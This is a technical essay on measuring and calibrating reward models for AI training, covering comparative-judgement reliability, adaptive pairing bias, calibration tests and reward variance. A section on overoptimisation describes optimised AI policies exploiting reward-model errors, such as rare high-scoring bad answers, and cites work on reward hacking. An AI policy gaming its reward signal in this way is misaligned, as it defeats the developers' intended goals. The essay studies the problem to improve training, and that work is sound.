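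The reliability estimate is itself unreliable when labels are scarce. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) simulated random comparisons of 20 to 100 items and tracked the results after every label. On average, the variance of the values became accurate only after 24 to 119 comparisons per item, depending on the number of items and their true spread. Standard errors became accurate sooner, after 4 to 25 comparisons per item. The reliability estimate was often close to the true value even when the variance was still too high, because errors in the estimate's two components partly cancelled. The paper recommends at least 41 comparisons per item. This number comes from the most demanding case tested, 20 items of similar quality, so larger sets may need fewer.

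The formula also assumes that no prior has shrunk the values. In the two-spike example, the observed variance is 0.11 and the average squared uncertainty is 0.85, so the formula gives an impossible reliability of about −6. With a prior, the true variance is roughly the sum of these two numbers, so the reliability is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.85) = 0.12, close to the squared correlation of 0.13.

*Scale Separation Reliability* explains that the reliability statistic came to comparative judgement from Rasch measurement, which models whether a person answers a test question correctly, and that it may not mean the same thing in both settings. Even a correct reliability figure can't show whether the judges valued the right qualities. If all the annotators reward length, the recovered values can be highly reliable and still measure length.

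### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive comparative judgement, like the entropy rule, selects pairs of similar estimated quality. Its supporters reported very high reliability from few comparisons. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability statistic, which can exceed 0.8 even if the judgements are random.

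An extreme case shows how this can happen. Take 100 equally good outputs in a provisional ranking, and compare each one only with its neighbours, ten times per pair. Errors add up along the chain, so the recovered values typically have a variance of about 6.7, or a standard deviation of 2.6. The usual standard error, as Verhavert and colleagues write it, is

1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the output's comparisons).

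This formula treats the opponents' values as known. With 20 comparisons per output, it gives a squared standard error of about 0.2. The reliability is then (6.7 − 0.2) / 6.7 = 0.97, even though the outputs don't differ. If the standard errors included the uncertainty about the opponents, the reliability would be close to zero.

Real adaptive schedules aren't simple chains, but they also concentrate comparisons on neighbours. Early luck makes the problem worse. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that when two strong items meet, one has to win, and its estimate rises sharply because it has beaten a strong opponent. Verhavert and colleagues add that adaptive pairing makes contradictory evidence less likely. An average item that wins its first few comparisons by luck will mostly meet highly rated items and rarely the average ones that would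 show its true level.

An adaptive schedule and a random one give the same maximum-likelihood fit if they produce the same labels. The bias arises because adaptive schedules more often produce labels that make the fit overstate the spread of values. Hamilton and Tawn simulated 1,000 assessments for each of three distributions of quality, with 100 items, 20 comparisons per item and a true standard deviation of 2. Under random pairing, all four penalties kept the bias small. Under Swiss pairing, which matches items with similar records, the estimates were too high for strong items and too low for weak ones, and only one penalty kept the overall spread close to 2.

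Pollitt, who developed the adaptive method, objected that Bramley's simulations didn't represent real assessments. Bramley's follow-up study therefore used examiners and 150 GCSE English essays, written for the exams that pupils in England take at 16. Eighteen judges compared adaptively chosen pairs, and sixteen others compared random pairs of the same essays. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in a round robin. Hamilton and Tawn refitted the data with different penalties and got these standard deviations:

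| Fitting method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | not finite | 1.52 |
| Firth's bias correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Adjustment based on win share | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary average opponent | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Small penalty on all pairs | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Larger penalty on all pairs | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, adaptive pairing stretched the scale to about three times the width that the combined data support. The reliability of the adaptive pairs was 0.97 in the original analysis, but 0.84 after a correction based on the round robin. The random pairs had a reliability of only 0.72, but their values correlated slightly better with outside measures.

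The adjustment based on win share, the most common in this field, helped little. It shrinks an item's value when the item has won or lost most of its comparisons, but adaptive pairing keeps most items' win shares near half. The penalty on all pairs acts as if every item had won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other item, so it penalises large gaps between items that were never compared. The stronger version of this penalty fits the adaptive data better but shrinks the values from the random data too much, so developers can't use one strength for every design.

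### The case for adaptive judgement

Kimbell, who worked on e-scape, accepts that the original algorithm inflated reliability. In one study of International Baccalaureate essays, the reported reliability was 0.95, but the rankings by two separate teams of judges correlated at only 0.64. If both sets of values had been that reliable, the correlation should have been about 0.95. In two studies of mathematics, the reported reliabilities were around 0.9 and the corresponding correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

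Kimbell argues for limiting adaptivity instead of abandoning it. He relies on simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, in which adaptive pairing with expert judges reached a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing. The inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and with inconsistent judges. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommend replacing the original target gap of 0.67 between paired items with a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5. They also recommend at least 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 with a gap of 2.5. According to Kimbell, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds would remove the inflation if the true standard deviation was 1.9. Bramley still asked whether adaptivity was worthwhile, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging.

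Measured by Fisher information, a comparison at a gap of 0.67 provides 90 per cent as much information as an exact tie, one at 1.5 provides 60 per cent, and one at 2.5 provides 28 per cent. If the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1.9, random pairs provide 50 per cent on average. Adaptive pairing limited to gaps of about 1.5 therefore keeps only a small advantage per label over random pairing, and at 2.5 the advantage disappears. This rough calculation counts only the information in single labels, but it suggests that the safeguards remove much of the efficiency that made adaptive pairing attractive.

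Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, tested a rule for selecting pairs that accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated values. It produced smaller standard errors than random selection, but similar ranking accuracy and reliability.

Comparing new items only with a reference set whose values are already fixed can also improve efficiency. Verhavert and colleagues first estimate the reference values from comparisons that an algorithm chooses without regard to earlier results. They then match each new item with references close to its current estimate. The fixed values anchor the scale, so errors in the new items' estimates can't compound. In a real assessment and a simulation, this method required fewer comparisons without reducing accuracy or inflating the spread of the values. For chatbot answers, a developer would need references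 for each prompt, or annotators who can compare answers to different prompts.

These studies all fit a separate value to each item. A feature-based reward model can link outputs even when no chain of comparisons connects them, so adaptive pairing may stretch its scale less. A stretched scale matters less for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the values, than for reinforcement learning, which uses their size.

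### Do the values survive a refit?

A bootstrap tests how much the values depend on the particular labels collected. It samples the original labels with replacement to make a dataset of the same size, refits the model, and repeats this many times. Each draw leaves out about 37 per cent of the labels, which can disconnect a sparse comparison graph, so the method suits a separate-value model only if each output has many labels. For a neural reward model, developers should draw whole prompts or annotators instead of single labels, because labels from the same ranking or person are not independent.

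An ordinary bootstrap also misses the bias from adaptive pairing, since it reuses pairs that early luck helped to choose. Hamilton and Tawn therefore simulate the whole process:

1. Fit values to the real labels.
2. Keep the pairs from the first, random round and simulate new labels for them from the fitted values.
3. Use the original selection rule to choose the later pairs, simulating their labels in the same way.
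4. Refit the model and record how far each value has moved from the value in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then subtract the average movement from the value in step 1.

If an output has a fitted value of 3 and the simulated fits average 3.8, its corrected value is 2.2. With 40 repetitions, this correction removed nearly all the bias in Hamilton and Tawn's simulations, whichever penalty they used. The spread of the simulated values also gives a confidence interval. However, the analyst needs to know the exact selection rule, and Hamilton and Tawn couldn't correct the values for the GCSE essays because the details of that rule weren't available. AI developers know their own rules, but they would have to retrain the reward model after every simulated batch.

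An easier check is to measure how much the gaps vary across an ensemble of reward models trained on the same labels. Large variation shows that the labels don't determine the gaps well. Small variation is weaker evidence that the gaps are accurate, because the models may share the same errors.

Training two models on separate halves of the labels is a stronger test, similar to using two teams of judges. If the gaps from the two halves have a correlation of c, the reliability of a model trained on all the labels is approximately

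2c / (1 + c).

If the values recovered from two halves of the labels have a correlation of 0.6, the values recovered from all the labels have a reliability of 0.75, assuming that doubling the labels halves the noise variance. The two halves must also come from separate rounds of selection, because when one actively selected dataset is split, the same chance results early in selection affect both halves.

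Results that are stable on average can still depend on a few labels. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the labels whose removal would most change a Bradley-Terry ranking of chatbots. They found that removing very few could change which model came first.

The version of Chatbot Arena with 136,000 comparisons of 53 models has about 5,100 comparisons per model. By a rough calculation, removing one of a model's wins near a tie lowers its value by about 2/5,100, or 0.0004. If the top two models differ by 0.01, removing about 26 of the leader's wins, or 0.02 per cent of the dataset, is enough to reverse their order.

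But a gap of 0.01 is only a quarter of its standard error, so an ordinary confidence interval would show that the order is uncertain. If the gap were two standard errors, reversing the order would take about 200 removals, which is still only 0.15 per cent of the data. Removing the most influential labels can therefore overturn results that would usually survive random resampling.

This finding is about ranking whole chatbots, each with its own free value, not about reward models. When the best answers to a prompt have nearly equal values, dropping a few labels may also change which answer a reward model ranks first. This does little harm if the answers really are equally good, so developers should check how much the gap between their values changes as well as whether their order does.

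## Do reward gaps predict how often people agree?

A gap of 1 between two values predicts that people will prefer the higher-valued output 73 per cent of the time. The model is calibrated at that gap if people prefer the higher-valued output in about 73 per cent of held-out comparisons where the gap is close to 1. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because a correctly ordered pair counts the same whether the model predicted 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

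### Comparing predictions with frequencies

The test has four steps:

1. Turn the reward gap of each held-out pair into a probability with the logistic function.
2. Sort the pairs into bins with similar probabilities.
3. In each bin, compare the average prediction with the share of labels that went that way.
4. Plot the observed shares against the predictions. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, the points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal.

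The order in which a dataset stores each pair can bias the test. If the preferred output always comes first, the first output wins every comparison in every bin, so even a perfect model looks wrong. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. A developer can instead check how often the output with the higher predicted reward wins. This gives only the half of the diagram above 50 per cent, but the other half is its mirror image.

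Suppose 800 held-out pairs fall into four bins of 200:

| Predicted | Observed | Difference | Prediction with gaps multiplied by 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 4 points | 56% |
| 70% | 62% | 8 points | 62% |
| 80% | 69% | 11 points | 69% |
| 90% | 78% | 12 points | 78% |

This model is overconfident. In the last bin, a prediction of 90 per cent comes from a gap of log(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. An observed share of 78 per cent corresponds to a gap of log(0.78/0.22), or 1.27. The gaps in this bin are therefore too wide, and multiplying them by 1.27/2.20, or about 0.58, would correct them. With 200 pairs, the observed share has a standard error of 3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 pairs, the standard error would be 9 points.

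Three numbers summarise such a test. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

sum over bins of (share of all pairs in the bin) × |observed share − average prediction|.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the first output wins and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The log loss is the training loss, averaged over the held-out pairs. Multiplying the gaps by 0.58 lowers the ECE from 8.75 per cent to almost zero, the Brier score from 0.226 to 0.217 and the log loss from 0.652 to 0.624, but leaves accuracy at 66 per cent.

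A low ECE alone is weak evidence of a good model. A useless model that predicts 50 per cent for every pair has an ECE of zero if the order within each pair is random. The problem shows in its Brier score of 0.25 and its log loss of 0.693. Within a bin of equal predictions, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus q(1 − q), where q is the observed share. The second term falls only if the model separates clear pairs from close ones.

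Chance also inflates the ECE, because positive and negative differences don't cancel in it. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 500 pairs in ten equal bins would typically have an ECE of about 4 per cent if its predictions were spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent. With 5,000 pairs, the ECE would be about 1.4 per cent.

Some models also give upper and lower bounds on each preference probability. *RewardUQ* measures how far the observed win rate in each bin falls outside these bounds. For example, a lower bound of 80 per cent adds 10 points of error in a bin where the output wins 70 per cent of the time. Bounds of 0 and 100 per cent always score perfectly, so this measure is useful only alongside one that rewards narrow bounds.

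### Rescaling the gaps

Temperature scaling divides every gap by one positive number T:

p = σ(gap / T).

In the example, T is 1/0.58, or about 1.7. A developer would normally choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of calibration pairs, rather than set it from a single bin, and then measure the result on other pairs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) does this for each reward model, fitting T on 11,026 pairs and then computing the log loss and Brier score on 11,535 pairs with different prompts.

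Dividing all gaps by T is the same as dividing all values by T, which keeps the outputs in the same order, so no predicted winner changes. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) states that, for models that score steps of reasoning, the method keeps the ranking and adjusts only how sharp the probabilities are.

Platt scaling adds a second number:

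p = σ(a × gap + b).

Any positive a has the same effect as a temperature of 1/a. For comparisons, b should normally be zero, because swapping the two outputs changes the sign of the gap, and the two resulting probabilities add up to one only if b is zero. A nonzero b makes sense if annotators tend to favour whichever output they see first.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as fitting a non-decreasing step function from reward scores to observed win rates. The corrected probabilities may not correspond to any set of values. Suppose A, B and C are spaced one unit apart in reward, and the fitted function turns a gap of 1 into 70 per cent and a gap of 2 into 75 per cent. The log-odds are 0.85 for each neighbouring pair, so consistent values would require log-odds of 1.69 between A and C, but 75 per cent gives only 1.10.

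According to the guide, the right correction also depends on the kind of prompt. Suppose a model predicts 80 per cent agreement for every pair in a bin that is half coding questions and half requests for poems. Annotators agree with it on 95 per cent of the coding pairs and 65 per cent of the poetry pairs. The average is 80 per cent, so the ECE for the bin is zero, although every prediction is 15 points off. Correcting them would require multiplying the coding gaps by 2.1 and the poetry gaps by 0.45, which a single temperature can't do. Separate reliability diagrams for different kinds of prompt would reveal the problem.

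### One label, a majority or a share

The correct size of a gap depends on what the label records. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B:

| Label | Chance that it favours A | Matching gap |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator's choice | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of 5 annotators | 84% | 1.64 |
| Majority of 25 annotators | 98% | 4.0 |

A model trained on majority votes should therefore learn wider reward gaps than one trained on single labels. If a developer tests the first model on single labels, it will look overconfident, even if it predicts majorities perfectly.

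Taking the majority also removes the difference between a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote. This may partly explain why, as *Diverging Preferences* found, reward models often give gaps as large when annotators disagree as when they agree. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that several prominent developers train only on majority labels and treat the vote shares as noise. The Bradley-Terry loss can use the shares directly. In the earlier example, three of four annotators preferred A to B, so the best-fitting gap was log 3.

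With only one label per pair, a developer can't check the prediction for any particular pair, since a prediction of 70 per cent is compatible with either outcome. The developer can only check averages over groups of pairs, and a correct average can hide large errors. If a model predicts 70 per cent for every pair in a group, but the true shares are 95 per cent for half the pairs and 45 per cent for the rest, the predictions will look calibrated. Ten labels on each pair would reveal the difference between the two halves. With one label each, the developer would have to guess what distinguishes them, such as the topic, and sort the pairs by it.

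Even several labels measure a share imprecisely. Halpern and colleagues show that with n annotators per pair, the average squared difference between predicted and observed shares exceeds the true error by the average of

s(1 − s) / n.

Here s is the true share of people who prefer the first output. If s is 70 per cent, the excess is 0.21 with one annotator and 0.053 with four. A perfect model tested with four annotators would therefore seem to miss by about 23 percentage points on a typical pair. The excess is the same for every model tested on the same pairs, so it doesn't distort comparisons between models. With at least two labels per pair, the developer can estimate the excess from the disagreement between annotators and subtract it.

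### Why the test pairs should be random

Active selection changes which predictions a test covers. Suppose a model is well calibrated on near-ties, but predicts 90 per cent agreement on clear pairs where people agree only 78 per cent of the time. If the entropy rule selected the test pairs and only 10 per cent of them were clear, the ECE would be 1.2 per cent. In a random sample with 40 per cent clear pairs, it would be 4.8 per cent.

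A test on actively chosen pairs can also miss stretching like that in the GCSE essays, where adaptive pairing spread the recovered values about three times too widely. Two essays that are really 1 apart could then appear 3 apart, giving a prediction of 95 per cent agreement where judges agree 73 per cent of the time. Testing on random pairs would reveal this. If the preferences don't fit one scale, the best-fitting values also depend on which pairs are chosen, so calibration on one set of pairs doesn't carry over to another.

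The developer should therefore set aside random pairs before active selection starts. These pairs should come from the prompts and outputs on which the model will be used, which may differ from the pool that supplied the training pairs.

### What published tests have measured

In an early test, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared reward gaps with people's choices between chatbot answers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' labels, and held out 35 per cent of the comparisons instead of their usual 5 per cent to measure calibration more precisely. Models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with them a little more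 often than the gaps predicted.

Calibration was worse among answers with high values, which the researchers attributed to a lack of training data in that range. They warned that reward gaps predict people's choices only within the tested range and for answers like those in the training data.

A separate test set shows that reward gaps can be badly misleading outside that range. In the worst case, one answer to a question about American presidential elections admitted ignorance, while the other was detailed and well written but contained subtle errors. The reward models gave the second a much higher reward. The researchers wrote both answers themselves, whereas the training data contained only answers from language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a related problem in which a correction fitted to early answers becomes invalid as training changes the policy and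 shifts the values.

Zhou and Biyik compared the calibration of their subspace filter and four other methods on one simulated walking task, using three random seeds. The filter had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but an ensemble trained on actively chosen pairs had a lower Brier score, which suggests that the ensemble was better at telling clear pairs from close ones. A program drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the test measures how well each method recovers probabilities when the formula is right, but not whether the formula describes people.

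Other recent work tests whether a model's confidence matches correctness, not how often people agree. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in 186,000 chatbot exchanges instead of on comparisons. They measured calibration on RM-Bench, which labels one answer in each pair as better. They fitted Platt scaling to half of the medium-difficulty pairs and found an ECE of 2.76 per cent on the other half. ArmoRM, an older reward model, had an ECE of 8.81 per cent, but the comparison is fair only if its reward gaps were rescaled in the same way.

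The 2.76 per cent figure shows that accuracy rose with the gap roughly as a logistic curve predicts. It is little evidence about the original gaps, because Platt scaling would have removed any uniform error in their size. But the same study also found higher accuracy on larger gaps without any rescaling. The model's scores run from 1 to 4, and when Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap of at least 0.2, about half the pairs remained and accuracy on them was 87 per cent. Over all pairs it was 77 or 78 per cent, depending on the size of the model. A developer could accept the model's choice when the gap is wide and send the other pairs to people.

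*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to give each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. On the benchmark RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.7 per cent for the original language model, 10.6 per cent after training on preferences and 5.2 per cent after further training with labels of "good", "normal" or "bad". These figures compare the model's confidence with the correct label for each answer, which GPT-4o and people had checked. They measure how reliable the model's confidence is when it rates a single answer, which is useful for setting a minimum standard, but not how well it predicts the share of people who would prefer one answer to another.

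The method's own preference probability also needs an adjustment before anyone can test it that way. It is the chance that A's rating exceeds B's, and equal ratings count for neither. If A and B are each equally likely to be rated 5, 6 or 7, the formula gives A a 33 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. Adding half the probability of a tie to each side would fix this.

### Several reward models for divided opinion

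A calibrated gap can show that 70 per cent of people prefer one answer, but a policy trained on a single reward still moves towards that answer for everyone. Halpern and colleagues propose a small set of reward models with weights that add up to one. The predicted share of people who prefer A to B is the total weight of the models that give A the higher value. The set is pairwise calibrated if these predictions match the true shares. Its error, ε, is the average squared difference between the predicted and true shares.

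A set containing every annotator's own reward function would match their preferences perfectly but be far too large. A random sample of k annotators' reward functions would have an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any target squared error ε, a set of size proportional to 1/ε can always achieve it. They also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often while losing only a limited amount of calibration.

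Finding a set of models that perfectly matches the observed shares is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with every share known. The researchers therefore build the set one model at a time. They train each new model on the difference between the observed shares and the current predictions, add it to the set and adjust all the weights. They don't need to know which annotator gave which label.

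The method was tested on four datasets, three with judgements from people and one with judgements from AI models. The datasets averaged 3.5 to 10 judgements per pair. In many cases, a set of two to four reward models predicted the share of judgements favouring each answer on new prompts better than any single model that always sides with one answer could. Such a single model predicts either 0 or 100 per cent, so its squared error on a pair is at least the square of the minority's share, or 0.09 when opinion splits 70 to 30. Using more than about six models brought little further gain.

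A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70 per cent share, with a reward gap of 0.85, so predicting shares is a weak reason to prefer a set of reward models. A stronger reason is that the set's members rank answers differently, so a developer can train a separate policy on each one and show users several answers or let them choose. A set can also reproduce some cycles that no single scale can, such as Condorcet's example with three groups of annotators. However, many mixtures of people can produce the same shares, so the set's members need not correspond to real groups. Pairwise shares also don't determine how many people would rank an answer first out of three or more.

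### Does anything matter besides the order?

Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward model doesn't need to be calibrated. If it puts every pair in the right order, its values are an increasing function of the true ones, so the answer with the highest value is the best one. They therefore propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

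Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model only to pick the highest-scoring answer, so squaring a set of positive values, or dividing them all by ten, doesn't change the choice. Calibration can therefore matter very little. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to estimate the probability that an AI agent's attempt at fixing a program had succeeded. With two successful attempts in the training data for each failed one, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 8 per cent, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts solved 62.0 per cent of tasks. With one success for every eight failures, the ECE rose to 35 per cent, but the same method still solved 60.2 per cent.

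Sun and colleagues tested their reward models only with best-of-N sampling, so their experiments couldn't reveal problems in uses that depend on the size of the reward gaps.

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the answers a policy might give, so the sizes of the reward gaps matter as well as the order of the answers. Suppose one policy always gives an answer worth 1, while another gives answers worth 0 and 1.8 equally often. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.9. Squaring the values keeps the three answers in the same order but gives the second policy the higher average, 1.62 against 1. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good reason to use the reward model's value directly as the reward. They suggest that penalising bad answers more heavily might be better, which would also keep the order but change the learned policy.

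Gap size also matters when training weighs the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength β is 0.5, the ideal policy gives the better answer 99 per cent of the time with the overconfident gap of 2.20 from the first example, and 93 per cent of the time with the corrected gap of 1.27.

A developer can compensate for a uniform error without measuring calibration. Multiplying every gap by 0.58 has the same effect as making the penalty 1.7 times as strong, and developers usually tune the penalty anyway. An error that varies between prompts is more serious. In the example with code and poems, the model gives both kinds of pair a gap of 1.39, but the correct gaps are 2.94 for code and 0.62 for poems. Any single penalty strength will push the policy too hard on poems, too weakly on code, or both. The same problem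 arises when a developer adds a helpfulness reward to a safety reward, because the relative size of their gaps determines how much of one the policy will give up for the other.

Some rules for selecting pairs also depend on calibration. A label's Fisher information includes the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at the predicted agreement of 90 per cent but 0.17 at the true agreement of 78 per cent. D-optimality and information gain would therefore undervalue such pairs compared with near-ties. The entropy and largest-gap rules use only the order of the gaps' sizes, so a uniform error doesn't affect them.

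Shum and colleagues also report on two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt. Choosing attempts with them raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The first had about a third of the second's calibration error, but it was also better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones across all tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in training came from calibration.

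## Do these checks predict how well the reward model trains a policy?

Shum and colleagues' two reward models were almost equally useful for picking the best attempt, but they differed more in how useful they were for reinforcement learning. Other studies have found a similar pattern. Scores on held-out comparisons often predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, but they don't reliably predict how well it trains a policy.

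### How optimisation finds rare errors

Held-out comparisons usually contain the same kinds of output as the training comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that an optimised policy may produce outputs that were rare or absent in that data, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good behaviour from the policy.

Suppose a reward model gives a very high value to one kind of bad answer, which the starting model writes once in 1,000 attempts. Only about 0.2 per cent of held-out pairs contain such an answer, so it barely affects the reward model's accuracy. Best-of-n sampling selects a bad answer whenever one is among the candidates, which happens 1.6 per cent of the time with 16 candidates and 63 per cent with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can produce bad answers even more often. If the bad answer's value is 5 above all the others and the penalty strength is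 0.5, the ideal policy writes it 96 per cent of the time.

*CriticHack* (2026) reports an example from robot control. A visual reward model distinguished successes from failures well overall, which hid its errors on attempts where the robot handled the wrong object. Optimising a policy against this model could increase both task successes and wrong-object failures.

### When more optimisation makes outputs worse

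In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised against each one and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose at first and then fell while the smaller model's reward kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

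Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, so that d grows as the policy drifts. The gold reward followed these formulas:

- best-of-N sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward is 0.90 with 16 candidates, peaks at 1.00 with about 147 and falls to 0.75 with 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

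Larger reward models and more labels both gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. A penalty on drift only had the effect of stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold reward at a given amount of drift.

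The true reward falls only if errors matter more among the highest-scoring outputs, like the rare bad answer above. Random noise doesn't necessarily have this effect. If the learned value is the true value plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the true value, half of any gain in the learned value is, on average, a gain in the true value, so the true reward still rises.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rewards based on written grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward climbed to 72 per cent.

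The true reward doesn't always fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and others in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. Developers can slow overoptimisation by retraining the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy changes, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each round helps less than the one before.

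### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They assume that the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and prove that the gain in average true reward is at most

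s √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of labels, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a prompt. M labels involve at most 2M answers, so at best they can identify the best relevant answer among those. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with n. If p is 1, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average. Doubling the labels raises the useful limit on K by about 0.69, roughly the same as doubling N in best-of-N sampling.

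To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. They recorded each reward model's highest gold reward with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this reward, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the results support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula.

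The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which developers can't do. They used no human labels and trained no policies by reinforcement learning. The theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers' values, so it doesn't cover active selection.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A reward model can also fail by hardly changing the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance. Reward variance is the variance of the rewards that the model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt, and it equals half the average squared reward gap between two such answers.

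In a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer, and leaving out the drift penalty, training changes the score of answer y at the rate

(probability of y) × (value of y − average value).

If all the likely answers have nearly the same value, the second factor is close to zero and the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

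Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and two reward models value them as follows:

| | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.13 |
| Initial growth rate of true reward | | 0.0011 | 0.039 |

Model 2 puts B and C in the wrong order, but training a policy with it initially increases the true reward 35 times as fast as training with Model 1. Best-of-N sampling would pick A with either model.

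Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. With Model 2, a policy that writes only A and B, equally often, has a variance of 0.16. A policy that writes only B and C has a variance of 0.0025, and training slowly moves it towards the worse answer. A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another, which a single ranking of reward models can't show.

Multiplying all values by c multiplies the variance by c². Multiplying Model 1's values by 40 would raise its growth rate to 0.044, slightly above Model 2's. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. Even then, the policy's answers get similar values if the model's large gaps are all between answers the policy rarely writes. Scaling the values up also weakens the drift penalty relative to the reward. In some set-ups, rescaling changes little. Gao and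 colleagues expected it to have almost no effect on their training runs because their optimiser adapts to the size of the gradients.

Errors can also raise the variance. For example, adding random noise to every value would raise it without improving the reward model. High variance is therefore useful only if the reward model usually gives the better of two options the higher value.

### Experiments on reward variance

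Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself instead of from UltraFeedback. They also took the model that served as the true reward and shrank the gaps between its scores without changing their order. The table shows some of the results.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
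|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when training on the learned models and could start to fall.

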